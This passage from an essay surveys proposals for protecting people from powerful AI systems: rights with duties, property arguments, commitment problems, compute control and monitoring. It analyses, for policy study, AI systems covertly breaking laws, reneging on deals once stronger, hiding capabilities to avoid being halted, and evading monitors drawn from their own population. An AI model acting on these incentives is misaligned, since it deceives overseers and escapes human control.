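Steven Byrnes compared this to giving burglars money so that they no longer have to pick locks. He argued that whatever the law forbids, an AI system will look for secret ways to do it if it would benefit. For example, a system that could own property might make even more paperclips if it could also evade taxes.

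Barnett answered that people want different things too, yet mostly live in peace, because they rarely gain from crime where institutions work well. Byrnes thinks this gives institutions too much credit, because almost everyone also wants the approval of people they respect, which keeps most police officers and judges honest even when nobody is watching. In a society of AI systems without this motive, the systems enforcing the rules would need monitoring, and so would the systems monitoring them.

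Human history can't easily settle this disagreement, as the essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out. People without empathy live among a majority who have it, so their behaviour does not show how a whole society of such people would act.

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would at least make punishment possible. A fine is little threat to an AI system that expects its owner to delete it anyway, but it is a threat to one with savings. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on AI systems buying weapons or political influence and on improving their own abilities without human oversight. AI systems might also have to keep records of how they use compute. The penalty for breaking such a rule would depend on how much the breach helped the system escape human control, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone.

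### Who would keep the law once people had nothing to sell?

Mohseni objects that repeated trade supports the law only while future trade is worth more to an AI system than breaking its agreements. If each contract in Salib and Goldstein's example were worth 0.03 instead of 3, the two sides would need about 167,000 contracts to gain more than they could from an attack. If people had nothing to offer, no number of contracts would be enough. A law could still bind AI systems then, but something would have to enforce it. Mohseni argues that this would be either another AI system, whose attitude to people would then matter, or a constraint built into the system itself, which is a form of alignment.

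Based on Hanson's condition about shared law, one could reply that AI systems may need secure property to deal with each other, even if they never trade with people. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why short people don't get together and kill all the tall ones. His answer is that they know blond people might be next, and that nobody could say where the killing would end.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi (2026) makes the same argument about Alaska. The other 49 American states could change the constitution, defeat Alaska in a war and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and the economy would collapse.

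Suppose that people own 10% of everything and AI systems own the rest. Seizing people's property would make the AI systems about 11% richer. But if they then feared each other, and this fear cut the value of all property by more than 10%, they would end up with less than before. If people owned only 1%, a fall of just over 1% would leave the AI systems worse off. A small human share could therefore be safer, unless taking so little from people frightened no one.

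*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives another reason why a majority might keep the law. Anyone planning to rob a minority must recruit allies, and the more they need, the more likely it is that someone they approach will report them. This could protect people even if they were powerless, as long as power was spread among many AI systems. Three AI systems that together had as much power as everyone else would find it much easier to plan a robbery.

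Assadi accepts that the argument fails in three cases. A single AI system might become so powerful that it needed no one's cooperation. AI systems might become so good at cooperating that they no longer needed property law. Or they might agree on laws that protect AI systems but not people. Assadi considers the first case unlikely, and puts the chance of AI improving its own software in a runaway process at 5% to 10%. On the second, Assadi points out that Amazon is far better organised than a beach ice cream seller but doesn't take his property.

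The third case has troubling precedents. In the 1830s, the United States forced the Cherokee off their land without making its own citizens' property insecure. Assadi argues that this was a mistake that harmed the United States, because other tribes had less reason to trust its offers and its wars with them got worse. But the removal also shows that a majority can exclude a clearly marked group and keep its own property law. Assadi thinks people would be most at risk if a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly.

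In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson therefore recommends that people and robots live and work together under the same institutions, so that many alliances include both. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that separate laws for people and AIs would be especially dangerous because they would create a dividing line where protection could stop.

This makes Salib and Goldstein's duties harder to design. The duties would restrict AI systems' privacy and their ability to copy themselves, which may be sensible given how fast software can multiply. But rules that apply only to AI systems also clearly distinguish them from people. Rules for any person, firm or AI system that controls more than a certain amount of compute would make the distinction less obvious.

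### Why a growing power can't promise today's terms

Even if a peaceful deal would benefit both sides now, one of them may not keep it later. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which people and AI systems are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI systems' chance of winning later rises to 90%, they can expect 72% from fighting, and they may break a deal that gives them less.

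| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems' chance of winning | 50% | 90% |
| Share AI systems expect from war | 40% | 72% |
| Share people expect from war | 40% | 8% |
| Share people could get in a peaceful deal | 40% to 60% | 8% to 28% |

AI systems might promise today that people will always have half. But later they could expect 72% from a war, so they would do better by breaking the promise. People can foresee this, so they might fight now, when they can expect 40%, instead of waiting for a deal that gives them at most 28%. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would be better off if the promise were believable, but the side growing stronger cannot make it believable just by giving its word.

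People may have the less violent option of stopping AI from becoming more capable and independent. In Proposition 5, Mohseni considers people who have an agreement with AI and can still halt its development. The numbers below are an invented example of their choice.

| What happens | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| People halt development and keep today's agreement | 12 | 12 |
| Development continues and the two sides bargain again later | 5 | 95 |
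| Development continues and the AI must leave people 20 | 20 | 80 |

Without a binding promise, people do better by halting development, even though both sides could get much more if it continued. They let it continue if the promise is binding. The AI would gain from accepting any promise that left it more than 12, so people could ask for as much as 88. Once people can no longer halt development, the AI has no reason to give them more than 5. An agreement is therefore worth far more to people if they make it while they can still halt development.

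The hard part is making the promise binding, because the AI may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. Giving people something now, such as company shares, is safer than promising to share profits with them in 20 years, although they would still need courts to protect the shares. Mohseni also treats people as one party, but one country might halt while another carried on.

Moderate alignment can make halting more likely. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt in more cases when the AI is moderately aligned than when it is not aligned at all, because they already have a better deal to protect. If the AI is aligned enough, they never need to halt.

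People also need to know when to halt an AI system. Suppose they will halt any system that a test shows to be highly capable, that continuing is worth 100 units to the system, and that testers catch half of all attempts to cheat. A capable system then gains by pretending to be weak if it gives up less than 50 units by doing so. It has this incentive whether or not it cares about people, so hiding its abilities is not evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

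### Stopping selfish AI systems from taking over

An agreement with today's AI systems could also fail if different systems replace them. Under Mohseni's Proposition 7, discussed earlier, selfish systems take over unless they lose to penalties, on average, at least the share that generous systems leave to people.

Suppose this share is 10% and selfish systems lose 30% of their resources when caught. Catching half of them is enough because the average penalty is then 15%, but catching only 30% of them lowers it to 9%, which is too little.

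If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, detection could fall that far as selfish systems spread.

| Share of AI systems that are selfish | Chance of catching a selfish system | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 12% |
| One third | 33% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% | 9% |

Selfish systems die out if they make up less than one third of the population, and take over if they make up more. Doubling the penalty to 60% would raise this tipping point to two thirds. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that detection doesn't fall as selfish systems spread.

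Customers could also punish a selfish system by no longer using it. But they would need to know how each system treated people, and to care enough to choose a generous one even if a selfish one was cheaper.

### What each proposal needs in order to work

The proposals for protecting people guard against different losses, and most depend on a government or court that AI systems and their owners have to obey.

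| Proposal | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights for AI systems | AI systems gain from trading with people, or need the same law among themselves | AI systems agree to protect only each other |
| Broad ownership of AI capital | Most people receive assets before they lose their wages, and courts protect those assets | People have to sell, or the price of necessities rises faster than their income |
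| Taxes and transfers | Governments can collect the money and want to spend it on the public | AI owners move their capital abroad, or governments stop needing public support |
| Control of compute | A few suppliers make chips that AI systems can't replace | Those suppliers keep the benefits, or AI systems learn to make the chips |
| Rules for agent markets | Regulators can see agents' trades and hold someone responsible | Business moves to markets without such rules |
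| An AI representative for every person | Everyone has a capable and loyal agent, and something to trade | The agent finds no buyer, or secretly works with the other side |
| Alignment | Developers can give AI systems lasting care for people and check that it is there | Less caring systems spread faster |

Ownership and taxes can provide the same income at first. In the earlier example of 100 people in an economy that produces 10,000 units, a public fund that owned a tenth of everything could pay each person 10 units a year, and so could a 10% tax. A later government could simply vote to lower the tax, but it would have to confiscate property to take the fund's shares. Hanson's and Assadi's arguments apply more directly to ownership, since AI owners would have to undermine the property rights they relied on themselves.

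A tax could be easier to adjust, for example if food became more expensive. But Salib and Goldstein warn that very high taxes could make AI systems' property rights worthless and remove the reason to cooperate. They note that few governments tax foreign companies that heavily, even though those companies can't vote, because that would drive away useful business. The same restraint might protect AI systems, but only while governments gain from trading with them.

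Controlling compute is the proposal most directly aimed at keeping people's leverage over AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked, which would hurt the AI systems more than it would hurt people. The system could deter an attack even if it were not certain to work. If an AI system would gain 10 units from a successful attack and lose 50 if people stopped it, it would lose on average by attacking once the chance of being stopped was above one in six. However, a false alarm could destroy a valuable industry.

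Rules for agent markets could help much sooner, while most agents still act for people, and so could AI representatives. Registration would show who was responsible for a trade, and a publicly funded agent could give poorer people representation as good as anyone else's. But neither would create demand for human work, so neither would protect people much if AI systems had no use for anything people sell.

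Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to dangerous abilities. In 2025, California enacted a law that requires AI companies to test whether their most advanced systems could give expert-level help with making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Salib and Goldstein write that AI systems are still property, with no rights or duties of their own. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AI workers should have property and contract rights because these would help the economy grow.

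Most of these measures would be easier to adopt while AI still depends on people. Mohseni, like Cotra, recommends tracking that dependence directly. Governments could then see their leverage shrinking even if employment had not yet changed.
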